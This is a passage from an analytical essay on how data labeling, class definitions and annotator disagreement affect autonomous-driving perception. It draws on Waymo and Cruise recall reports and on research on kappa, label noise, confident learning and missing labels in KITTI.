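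A labeling guideline that requires a minimum number of lidar points per object might contribute to collisions with chains, though there is no public evidence that Waymo's guideline has such a minimum. A chain two centimeters thick across a four-meter driveway has about an eighth of the visible area of an adult. If the minimum kept adults in the labels out to 50 meters, the chain would drop out at about 18 meters (50/√8), and a model might learn to ignore chains any farther away. A minimum wouldn't explain why cars hit gates, which are often large and easy to see.

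### School buses as priority vehicles

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the reason. The company had designed its cars not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. This is courteous when a city bus is trying to leave its stop. But while a car was waiting for a school bus, the system could conclude that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move on.

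The car was already yielding to the school bus, so grouping school buses with city buses had not removed the information it needed, even though the best action toward a school bus is different when its stop arm is out. Two rules applied, and the system wrongly put the need to get out of the way above the need to remain stationary. Waymo's remedy was to stop it from doing so.

The filing supports a link to a category, but the error it describes is in the ranking of rules, not in the labels. The ranking specified a value because it put a bus's progress ahead of a precaution for children. The category matters because it determined which vehicles the courtesy rule applied to. Somebody at Waymo had to decide that the rule covered school buses, and that decision is reasonable for most of a bus's journey.

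The history of the defect also shows the risk of judging categories in isolation. The priority rule predated the problem, which appeared only after a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. An engineer who reviewed the list of priority vehicles that July would have found no failures, and the problem could have appeared without any change to the list.

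Newer driving systems such as Waymo's use learned embeddings, which could make a fixed class list less important. Yet in the filing, Waymo explains this defect in terms of a named group, "priority vehicles." The term may be a simplification for the regulator and not a variable in the code, but it suggests that named categories still influenced how a commercial robotaxi behaved in 2025.

#### After the software fix

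Waymo said it knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions, and that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while a car passed a bus. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passings. According to Michigan Public (2025), the district wrote that one car went by "while the student was still in the road."

Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025, but the violations continued. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate. Opening the query does not mean the agency has found that the update failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified came after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes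 that the total number of incidents is confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

Part of the difficulty may be that Waymo and its regulator, NHTSA, use different categories of incident. Waymo's recall concerns cars that were stopped or stopping and then set off too early. In an information request to Waymo, NHTSA used a broader definition, which includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load or unload, for example by starting to extend its stop arm. NHTSA would count a car passing the bus without ever slowing down as an incident, but this would not match the defect Waymo described.

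One of the later incidents involved a plainly wrong label. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the morning of January 12, 2026. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car queried a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

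This case gives the most direct evidence of any here that a person's mistake about a category changed what a car did. The mistake was in an agent's instruction to one car at one moment, though, not in an annotator's training label. The car had correctly stopped and sent the agent the right question. Better training labels might have made the question unnecessary, but they wouldn't have corrected the agent's answer.

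Five other vehicles also passed the bus despite its signals, four of them before the agent replied, though this doesn't excuse the robotaxi. The NTSB is investigating this incident together with similar ones in Austin. It published a preliminary account in March 2026. The investigation was still open in November, and the NTSB had not announced a probable cause.

### A bendy bus in two sections

Finer categories do not always prevent such failures. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Cruise hit the back of a bendy bus, even though Cruise's software distinguished the front and rear sections of such buses. Benchmarks such as nuScenes are coarser and merge bendy buses with rigid ones.

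Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the March 23 collision. The bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car, and the system perceived both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, although the rear was in view and slowing. The car started braking too late to avoid hitting the bus.

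Cruise's prediction software relied on a guess about the hidden section of the bus instead of a measurement of the visible one. Software that represented the whole bus as one box might have done better, because it would have had only the visible section to use. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that extra detail is used well.

A single collision is weak evidence against fine categories. The software still has to account for the bend in an articulated bus, or it will mispredict where the rear goes in a turn. Cruise attributed the problem to prediction, and nothing in its report suggests that the labels were at fault. The faulty behavior began with a software release in January. Cruise released an update two days after the collision, so it probably didn't have to relabel its data first.

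### Construction zones and closed lanes

An annotator can draw a box around an object such as a bus, but a construction zone is an area defined by the arrangement of cones, signs, machines and workers. Annotators can label every cone correctly without recording that the lane beyond the cones is closed.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was in progress. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), first filed in June and amended in July, states that the Phoenix cars did not recognize the signs. It states that the Bay Area cars may have wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

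Those explanations have different implications for labeling. If the system didn't recognize the zone, the taxonomy may have lacked a suitable category for it, or the training data may have had too few examples. If the system recognized the zone but ranked another hazard as worse, the categories worked and the ranking was wrong. Driving between the cones fits either explanation, because a car can detect each cone but miss the closure, or detect the closure and enter anyway to avoid another hazard.

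Waymo's updated software recognizes construction zones better and gives them higher priority over other freeway hazards. Because Waymo changed both, we can't tell from the remedy which mattered more. The software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. This is a sensible application of Elkan's rule, because when a mistake would do enough harm, the car can act on a category that is merely possible.

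A recall in May over flooded roads is easier to interpret because the defect was in the system's response to a hazard it had detected. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable.

All of Waymo's driverless cars had the construction-zone software by June 29, but they were entering closed freeway lanes again by the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles. As of late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping the cars off freeways.

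"Closed lane" is a broader category than "construction zone", since police can close a lane without cones. In a rolling roadblock, for example, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* describes a Waymo car that tried to drive past one. Correctly labeling every vehicle in the roadblock "police car" would not, by itself, convey that nobody may overtake.

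So the June remedy may have relied on too narrow a category that didn't cover other closures. This can't be the full explanation, because California's regulator based its ban on repeated entries into active construction zones, which the June remedy was meant to prevent. The November recall therefore gives some reason to doubt that remedy, but it doesn't show whether recognition or priorities were still at fault.

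### Police hand signals

Waymo filed its other November recall after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo completed a software update on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall.

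In the nuScenes benchmark, police officers are in the same class as other pedestrians, so a system using only that class couldn't distinguish the people whose gestures it should obey. Waymo's car evidently could, at least in this case, since it had followed the directions. It more likely stopped following an instruction once the person who gave it was out of view, a problem that a separate class for police officers would not fix.

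A labeling guideline could conceivably have annotators record that an officer has told traffic to stop, and keep that attribute in place until the officer gives a new signal, even while a truck hides the officer from every sensor. This label would be unusual because it would describe an order still in force rather than anything visible in the recording. Alternatively, the planner could remember the order, with no change to the labels.

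## What agreement between annotators shows

A label for an officer's order to stop would be useful only if annotators applied it consistently. One annotator might mark the order as ending when the officer lowers his arm, and another when he waves the next car through. A developer can look for such differences by giving several annotators the same recordings and measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how much more often they give the same object the same label than they would by chance.

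### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of objects that get the same label from both annotators. It is misleading for rare classes. Suppose two annotators look at 1,000 objects and decide whether each is a wheelchair user:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 10 | 10 |
| First annotator: no | 10 | 970 |

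The two annotators agree on 980 of the 1,000 objects, or 98%. But 970 of those are objects that neither annotator labeled as a wheelchair user. Of the 30 objects that at least one of them labeled as a wheelchair user, they agree on only 10.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we'd expect if each annotator said "yes" at the same rate but at random. Each says "yes" to 2% of the objects, so p_e = 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, and kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the objects were wheelchair users and the annotators still differed on 20, observed agreement would again be 98%, but kappa would be 0.96.

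Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed share of label pairs that differ, and D_e is the share that would differ by chance if all the labels were shuffled among the objects. In the example these are 0.02 and 0.0392, so alpha is also about 0.49. Alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some labeled only part of the data.

Percent agreement and kappa are easy to confuse. Two researchers sorted the interview transcripts for Saeeda and colleagues, whose paper equated the resulting kappa of 0.8 with 80% agreement. A kappa of 0.8 means 80% agreement only if chance agreement is zero.

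Few studies of driving data report kappa for attributes of people. One exception is *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023), from the HUMAINT project of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Five annotators labeled the same 5,400 people from six driving datasets, and the paper reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

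| Attribute | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of transport | 95.0% | 68.8% | 0.84 |
| Sex | 76.3% | 37.6% | 0.62 |
| Skin tone | 73.5% | 48.1% | 0.49 |
| Age (adult or child) | 94.7% | 90.9% | 0.42 |

Age is about as reliable as means of transport by percent agreement, but it is the least reliable of the four by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Nearly everyone in the images is an adult, so annotators could agree on most of them by always choosing "adult."

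Kappa also has a weakness: when a class is rare, a handful of labels can change it a lot, so a reader is better off with the table of counts. If the two annotators in the first example settled 10 of their 20 disagreements as "yes", percent agreement would rise from 98% to 99% and kappa from 0.49 to 0.79. The usual verbal scales for kappa don't help much. Fleiss called anything from 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good", a guideline that Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe as arbitrary.

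### When annotators draw the boxes

In the example, somebody had already picked out the 1,000 objects. Annotators usually have to find the objects themselves, so they can also disagree about whether something is there and where it ends.

*KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) adapts alpha to this task. The method first matches boxes or masks from different annotators that overlap enough to count as the same object, then compares their classes. If an annotator had the image but drew nothing at that spot, the method enters "no object" as that annotator's label, which counts as a disagreement. If the annotator never had the image, the entry stays blank and doesn't affect the score.

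The overlap required to count as agreement depends on the data. The method compares the overlap between annotators' boxes on the same image with the overlap between boxes from different images, which can only be coincidental. It sets the threshold at the amount of overlap that is equally likely in both cases.

This procedure greatly changes alpha in the wheelchair example. If the annotators box only wheelchair users, the table leaves out the 970 objects that neither of them boxed. Alpha for the remaining 30 is −0.475, which on the method's own scale points to systematic errors in the guideline or the annotation process. If the annotators also box the other objects and label them "pedestrian", alpha returns to 0.49. The annotators are equally good at recognizing wheelchair users in both cases, so an agreement score is hard to interpret without the class list.

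Annotators who agree that an object is there rarely draw the same box. For *RipBench* (2026), a dataset of rip currents at beaches, two experts each redrew boxes on images that the other had annotated. The presence of a current was already settled, but the median intersection over union between their boxes was only about 0.8. If a benchmark required an overlap of 0.9, more than half of one expert's boxes would count as wrong when scored against the other's. Agreement on cars is probably better, because a car has clearer edges than a rip current.

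Teams often measure agreement on masks by counting pixels. Cordts and colleagues had two different annotators label each of 30 Cityscapes images, and 96% of the pixels got the same class. Large areas such as road and buildings contribute most of the pixels, so this percent agreement is weak evidence that annotators agree about riders. Leaving out pixels that either annotator had marked void raised the figure to 98%. Excluding them is reasonable because the benchmark ignores void areas, but at least half of the disagreement was in places that an annotator had found unclear.

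### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree because somebody was careless, the object is hard to see, or nobody has decided where the class ends. These causes have different remedies and produce different patterns in the data.

| Cause | Where the disagreements cluster | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | on certain annotators, scattered over all kinds of object | checks, more time per image |
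| Poor visibility | on dark, distant or hidden objects of any class | other sensors, other moments in the recording |
| Undecided definition | on one kind of object, even in plain view | a decision about the rule |

A developer can test for these patterns by recalculating alpha on parts of the data. If the score jumps when one annotator's labels are removed, that person is probably careless or has misunderstood something. If the score is low for only one class, the definition is more likely the cause. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also simulated groups of annotators who follow different conventions. In a group of six, one dissenter lowered the score less than an even split between two conventions.

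In one HUMAINT image, four annotators labeled one person a pedestrian and the next a cyclist, while the fifth reversed the labels, apparently by mistake. Fernández Llorca and colleagues interpret most four-to-one splits as errors and more even splits as a sign that the boundaries between labels are unclear.

Their counts for age support the second half of this reading better than the first. The five annotators split four to one on 336 people and three to two on 169. If they had all made mistakes independently at the same rate, 336 four-to-one splits would come with fewer than ten three-to-two splits, so carelessness can't be the main explanation for the three-to-two splits. But annotators could also answer "unknown", and at least one did in all but 37 of the four-to-one splits. Most of the lone dissenters on age therefore probably differed from the others in how cautious they were, rather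 than mistaking children for adults.

That caution could reflect poor visibility, although the study left out people whose boxes were smaller than 6,000 pixels. It could also reflect the lack of a firm rule about how sure an annotator has to be. HUMAINT's guideline reserves "kid" for people who are "clearly distinguishable" as children, and annotators may differ on what is clear. The researchers say they found it very difficult to set a clear criterion, despite training.

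Problems of visibility and definition are often linked like this. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used rule that a person sitting on a bicycle at a traffic light is a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground. The rule settles the definition, but annotators now have to see the person's feet, which are often blurred or hidden. A guideline could add that people whose legs are hidden count as riders, but annotators would then have another rule to remember.

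The same annotator can also label the same thing differently at different times. For *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016), an annotator labeled some images twice, and 82.4% of the pixels got the same label both times. Most of the differences were in how she drew the outlines, but in one image she labeled the same region "snow" the first time and "ground" the second. Both labels are correct, and because ADE20K let its list of classes grow without limit, the list had no rule for choosing between them.

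### What better instructions can do

Companies mostly respond to disagreement by adding to the guideline. The best experiment on whether this works used images from surgery. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 864 annotators outline surgical instruments in 234 video frames. They wrote three versions of the instructions, and each annotator saw only one:

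- a minimal text of 168 words
- a longer text of 446 words, with counterexamples and uncommon cases
- a text of 961 words with pictures, which also covered rare cases

The annotators came from four annotation companies and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Rädsch and colleagues compared their outlines with high-quality reference labels and counted an annotation as a severe error if it did not overlap the reference.

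The longer text made no significant difference. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the minimal text, and the improvement came mainly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, they outlined it about equally well with any version. The choice of annotator mattered even more. The odds of a severe error for company annotators were 0.09 times those for Mechanical Turk workers.

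The version with pictures also had twice as many words as the longer text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. An annotation company paid for the annotations and had employed the lead researcher, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison with Mechanical Turk. But the finding that longer texts don't help fits what annotators told Saeeda and colleagues about 140-page guidelines, and the company had no obvious interest in reaching it.

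A guideline can also be tested on AI models that are given little other information. Ma, Hua and Kong (2025), in *AutoExpert*, gave models the written class definitions from nuScenes and a few example images, then had them draw boxes in lidar data. Their best system reached a mean average precision of 25.4 out of 100, compared with 12.1 for the strongest earlier method. In tests that varied how many lidar scans the system combined, its best score was 61.2 for adults and 4.9 for children.

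Those scores are weak evidence of how clear the definitions are, because the models also had to work out three-dimensional boxes without having seen any examples, and newer models would probably do better. The individual errors are more informative. The guideline has annotators draw one box around a dense crowd of bicycles, but the system drew a box around each bicycle. The guideline also defines a bicycle as including its rider, which is not what most people mean by the word. Two sensible people who skipped the guideline would get both of these wrong in the same way, so they might agree perfectly.

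### A clear rule can be the wrong rule

High agreement shows that annotators apply a rule in the same way. It doesn't show that the rule is right for the vehicle.

The cyclist at the traffic light is a pedestrian under the one-foot rule and a rider under the Cityscapes definitions. Two teams could each apply their own rule with a kappa of 1 and still disagree with each other about every waiting cyclist who has a foot down. No agreement study could show which rule is better. To choose, a developer has to know what the planner will do with the label. If the planner uses it to predict where the cyclist will be in five seconds, the Cityscapes rule seems better.

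Developers can also raise agreement by merging classes. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), annotators sorted people in images from the web into six skin-tone types, with a kappa of 0.24. When the researchers grouped the same labels into lighter and darker, kappa rose to 0.59. Likewise, if HUMAINT had merged adults and children, every disagreement between those two labels would have disappeared, along with the information about who is a child. A team that judges its taxonomy by agreement therefore has a reason to drop difficult distinctions, even ones that matter on the road.

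Agreement also depends on how much the annotators have talked to each other. Before HUMAINT measured it, all five annotators labeled a set of images together in one room, wrote their answers on paper and discussed the differences until they agreed. This is good practice, and because the same people labeled the rest of the dataset, the figures are a fair guide to its labels. We can't infer from these figures whether five strangers with the same guideline would use the same age boundary for children. The published boundary is also uncertain, since the guideline describes a "kid" as up to about 12 years old and the results refer to children under 14.

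Some teams review labels even when annotators agree on them. For *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020), a third annotator reviewed images of streets at night that two others had labeled. The reviewer could challenge any label, and the three then discussed it. This can catch an error that two people share, such as taking a dark shape for a tree, but it is less likely to catch a definition error, because the reviewer uses the same definitions.

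### Human agreement as a ceiling for models

If annotators contradict each other in the test data, no model can match all of them. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, tried to calculate the highest score that contradictory labels allow. They took 5,000 images, each labeled by two people, from LVIS, a dataset of everyday objects in 1,203 classes. They treated one person's boxes as a model's detections and the other's as the reference labels, swapped the roles at random, and calculated mean average precision on 1,000 random samples of the images.

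The 95% interval was 62.6 to 67.5 out of 100. One of the best detectors at the time scored 66.8 on the same images. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concluded that models had enough capacity and that the labels were limiting their scores.

This is a useful warning about small improvements on a benchmark, but the interval isn't a strict ceiling. Suppose two annotators answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. They agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whereas a model that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time. A model can also exceed the ceiling by learning the habits of whichever group labeled most of the data, as Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge. Their conclusion about models doesn't extend to their other datasets. On chest X-rays, the best detector scored 31.4, below their estimated ceiling of 44 to 50.

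None of these images are driving data. Calculating a ceiling for a driving dataset would require at least a sample that two people labeled independently, and most public datasets provide only one label per object. A detector that reached the ceiling would agree with an annotator about as often as another annotator does. If the annotators all label waiting cyclists as pedestrians, the detector will too.

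### Whether to keep the disagreement

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that disagreement between annotators is often informative, because people disagree more about ambiguous examples, and a single "correct" label hides the ambiguity. Barbara Plank (2022) calls this disagreement human label variation. She works mainly on language, where a sentence can have two valid readings. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst summarize her four options for training: combine the labels into one, filter out the noise, learn from all the labels directly, or use a single agreed label together with the variation.

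Learning from all the labels takes only a small change to the cross-entropy loss. If six of ten annotators say "pedestrian" and four say "rider", the reference label becomes 0.6 and 0.4:

loss = −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to "pedestrian". The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, so the model learns to match the share of annotators who chose that label. With majority-vote labels, it would learn to predict p = 1.

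Schwirten and colleagues tested the opposite approach, discarding ambiguous examples from EuroCity Persons, a dataset of people in European streets. The dataset has only one label per person, so they used a model to estimate how annotators would have answered when asked whether each example was a human being. They scored each example from 0, if the estimated answers were all the same and definite, to 1, if annotators would have been evenly split or unable to tell. A detector trained without the examples that scored 0.65 or more had better precision and a better overall balance of errors. But it found slightly fewer people, especially those partly hidden, because partly hidden people are overrepresented among the ambiguous examples.

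That may be a good tradeoff for a benchmark, but it is a worse one for a vehicle if missing a person does far more harm than a false alarm. A person half hidden behind a parked van is one of the more important people to detect.

A vehicle must either yield to someone or drive on. This is an obvious objection to Aroyo, Welty and Plank, but the need to choose one action doesn't settle what the label should be. Under Elkan's rule, the planner needs a probability to weigh one error against the other, and a model trained on labels that record annotators' disagreement may give one that better reflects the uncertainty.

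But whether 0.6 is a useful probability depends on why the annotators disagreed. If the image is dark and six out of ten people think they see a pedestrian, 0.6 is at least a rough estimate of the chance that someone is there. If four of the ten were careless, it understates that chance, and a majority vote would be better. If all ten can see a woman on a bicycle with one foot on the ground, they disagree about how to classify her, and 0.6 doesn't measure uncertainty about what is there. Someone has to decide which class she belongs in, ideally after checking how the planner treats each class.

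Keeping annotators' disagreement in the data also costs more, because several people have to label the same item. HUMAINT could only afford to have all five annotators label 6% of its planned sample of 90,000 people, and one annotator labeled each of the others.

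## Wrong labels and wrong definitions

Having several people label the same object is a good way to reduce label noise, meaning reference labels that break the guideline's rules. It does little to fix definition errors, where annotators follow the guideline but its definitions are wrong for the purpose.

Suppose three annotators independently choose between two classes, and each makes a mistake 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if all three err or exactly two do:

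0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028

Majority voting among three annotators cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five annotators would cut it to 0.9%. The real gain is usually smaller, because annotators can all make the same mistake on a dark image.

A guideline can itself assign the wrong class. The one-foot rule, which labels a waiting cyclist as a pedestrian, arguably does this if the planner has to predict her path. Every annotator who follows the rule repeats the error, so more votes can't correct it and even make the labels slightly worse. Annotators who misapply the rule 10% of the time label 10% of these waiting cyclists as cyclists by accident, but a three-way vote reduces that to 2.8%.

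### The noise transition matrix

Researchers describe label noise with a noise transition matrix, a table of probabilities:

T(i, j) = P(the label is j, given that the true class is i)

Here is an invented example:

| True class | Labeled pedestrian | Labeled cyclist | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| cyclist | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Each row adds up to 1. The usual definition assumes that every example has a label, so it has no column for missing labels. Driving data needs this column because annotators often overlook objects.

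*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of noise:

- Random noise has the same error rate for every class, and every wrong class is equally likely.
- Class-dependent noise varies with the true class. In the table, cyclists become pedestrians more often than the reverse.
- Object-dependent noise varies with the object itself. A distant cyclist is more likely to get the wrong label than a nearby one, so each object x has its own matrix, T(x), and no single table can describe the noise.

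Much of the label noise in driving data probably depends on the individual object, since small and hidden objects are harder to label. But many methods assume that it depends only on the object's class, and *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still describes this assumption as standard.

The formula also requires a "true class", which someone has to define. Under the guideline's definition, a cyclist with a foot down is a pedestrian. When annotators always follow the guideline, every correct label has a probability of 1 and there is no noise. But if the true class is based on what the planner needs, these pedestrian labels are all wrong.

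A definition error is formally object-dependent noise with an error rate of 100%, but nobody could discover it from the labels. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2022) points out that the transition matrix T(x) can't be determined from noisy labels without further assumptions. If every cyclist with a foot down has the label "pedestrian", the data would look the same whether annotators labeled pedestrians correctly or mislabeled cyclists every time. The paper adds the assumption that similar objects have similar matrices, but this doesn't help here, because the waiting cyclists resemble each other and all have the same label.

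Studies of annotation quality often count both wrong labels and wrong definitions as errors. Saeeda and colleagues collected 18 error types, including wrong class labels, which are usually noise, and mismatches such as the taxonomy without trams, which is a definition error.

### How confident learning finds suspect labels

With only one label per object, a developer can't look for noise by comparing annotators. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, compare each label with a model's prediction instead. Their method works as follows:

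1. Split the data into parts, train a model on all but one, and have it predict class probabilities for the part it hasn't seen. Repeat until every object has a prediction from a model that did not train on its label.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class for objects with that label.
3. For each object, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, don't count the object.
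4. Compare that class with the object's label. If they differ, the label is suspect.
5. Remove the suspect labels, or have someone check them, and train the final model.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "cyclist". An object labeled "cyclist" is suspect if the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.85. If the model gives 0.7 to "pedestrian" and 0.3 to "cyclist", neither reaches its threshold, and the method doesn't count the object. The thresholds differ because a model may be less confident about some classes than others.

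Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after deliberately changing 20% of the labels. The method found 86% of the changed labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. A classifier trained without the flagged labels was right 91% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on all the data. The method may work less well on naturally occurring errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, the errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that people recognized.

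The method fails at step 1 when annotators have consistently followed a flawed rule. If the training labels follow the one-foot rule, the model learns it and might give a new cyclist with a foot down a 97% probability of being a pedestrian. Her label is also "pedestrian", so the method doesn't flag it. If one annotator broke the rule and labeled such a person "cyclist", the method would flag that label, even though it would have been more useful to the planner.

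Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, their method finds label errors exactly. Definition errors violate those conditions. One condition is that label noise depends only on the true class, but the one-foot rule affects only some cyclists. Another is that each label is more probable for objects of its own class than for objects of any other class. If a guideline puts all wheelchair users under "pedestrian", that label is as probable for them as for people on foot.

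Confident learning can still expose some problems with a class list. In ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, the most frequent conflicts included "projectile" with "missile" and "tub" with "bathtub". One class, "maillot", was listed twice. Annotators couldn't have chosen consistently between two names for the same thing, and the method detects that inconsistency. It can reveal that a rule is missing, but not that an existing rule is wrong.

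### Errors in well-known test sets

In an influential count of errors in test data, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the same method to ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. Five online workers reviewed each suspect example. On average, they confirmed 51% of the suspect labels as errors, which implied that at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong. For ImageNet, the figure was about 6%.

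Experts then checked a sample of ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them. Including these brings ImageNet's error rate to nearly 20%. But more than half of the problem pictures fit two classes. These are better described as definition errors, because ImageNet allows only one label per picture and even a perfectly careful annotator would have produced them.

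Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 image classifiers. Correcting the labels barely changed their ranking on the whole test set. On the mislabeled pictures alone, however, the classifier ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. This suggests that larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the labels.

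The comparison probably exaggerates the reversal, because it used only pictures where another model, ResNet-50, had disagreed with the label and workers had accepted its alternative. That favors ResNet-50, which rose from 20th place to second, and perhaps also ResNet-18, a smaller version of it. The study also couldn't determine whether the larger models had picked up the mistakes from training labels or because developers had tuned the models on the test data.

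### Missing objects in driving data

The most common error in driving data is an unlabeled object. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that looks for objects that a detector follows over several moments but no annotator has labeled. It ranks these objects by how plausible their size and speed are, given the existing labels.

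Kang and colleagues found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset. They also exhaustively checked one 15-second scene of their own data and found 24 objects that annotators had missed, 18 of which were among the tool's top suggestions. Leading annotation companies had labeled both datasets. In another case, the tool found a nearby motorcycle that both the annotators and an internal audit had missed, probably because other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

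These are almost certainly label noise, since no sensible guideline would exclude a nearby motorcycle. Other missing labels are harder to classify. Two studies relabeled images from KITTI, whose creators had marked some areas as "don't care". In these ignore regions, the scoring rules neither reward nor penalize a detection. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) relabeled pedestrians in 1,497 images, and *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven classes and three other datasets. The table shows how many unlabeled objects the studies found in KITTI under different criteria for which objects count.

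| Objects that count | Pedestrians, 1,497 images | All seven classes, 5,984 images |
|---|---|---|
| all visible objects | 683 | 17,371 |
| only those outside ignore regions | 341 | 4,933 |
| only those that are also at least 25 pixels tall | 228 | 1,441 |

Applying KITTI's ignore regions and a height limit based on its benchmark removes two thirds of the missing pedestrians from the count, and 92% of the missing objects in the larger study. Most of the missing labels are therefore not clearly label noise, but they may still be definition errors if a vehicle needs to notice people who are small in the image or standing in an ignored area. The remaining 228 pedestrians are a lot of noise, since the original annotators labeled only 896 in the same images. The new annotators were at least 80% sure about 97 of the 228.

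Even this division is uncertain, because the 2026 study found no explicit labeling policy for KITTI and had to infer one from the existing labels. The number of people labeled as sitting rose from 222 to 1,030. The original annotators may have overlooked the additional people or used a narrower definition of sitting, and without a written guideline, nobody can tell which.

Penquitt and colleagues counted 22,710 missing boxes in all of KITTI but only 1,026 wrong classes. At least 11 people judged each object by choosing from KITTI's own class list, and the study left out objects that they couldn't assign to a class. The low number of wrong classes is therefore good evidence that people apply the list consistently, but not evidence of whether the list is right for driving.

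Relabeling also produces new errors. Expert reviewers estimated that KITTI's original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and that the new labels still missed 11.6%. In the 2025 study, asking annotators only whether something was a pedestrian introduced several hundred errors. Penquitt and colleagues got better results by asking whether it was a real human and, separately, what the person was doing. Three of the study's authors worked for an annotation company, which has an interest in showing that careful labeling is worthwhile.

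Automatic tools help less with real errors than with artificial ones. In the 2026 study, three purpose-built methods did worse than ranking a detector's unmatched detections by confidence. On Cityscapes, that ranking found only 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were correct. Developers often test such tools on labels they have deliberately removed or changed. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a tool on simulated errors like these, but acknowledges that they are unlikely to cover every kind of real one. Many of the objects that annotators really missed are small, and detectors tend to miss small objects too.

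#### What happened to the detectors

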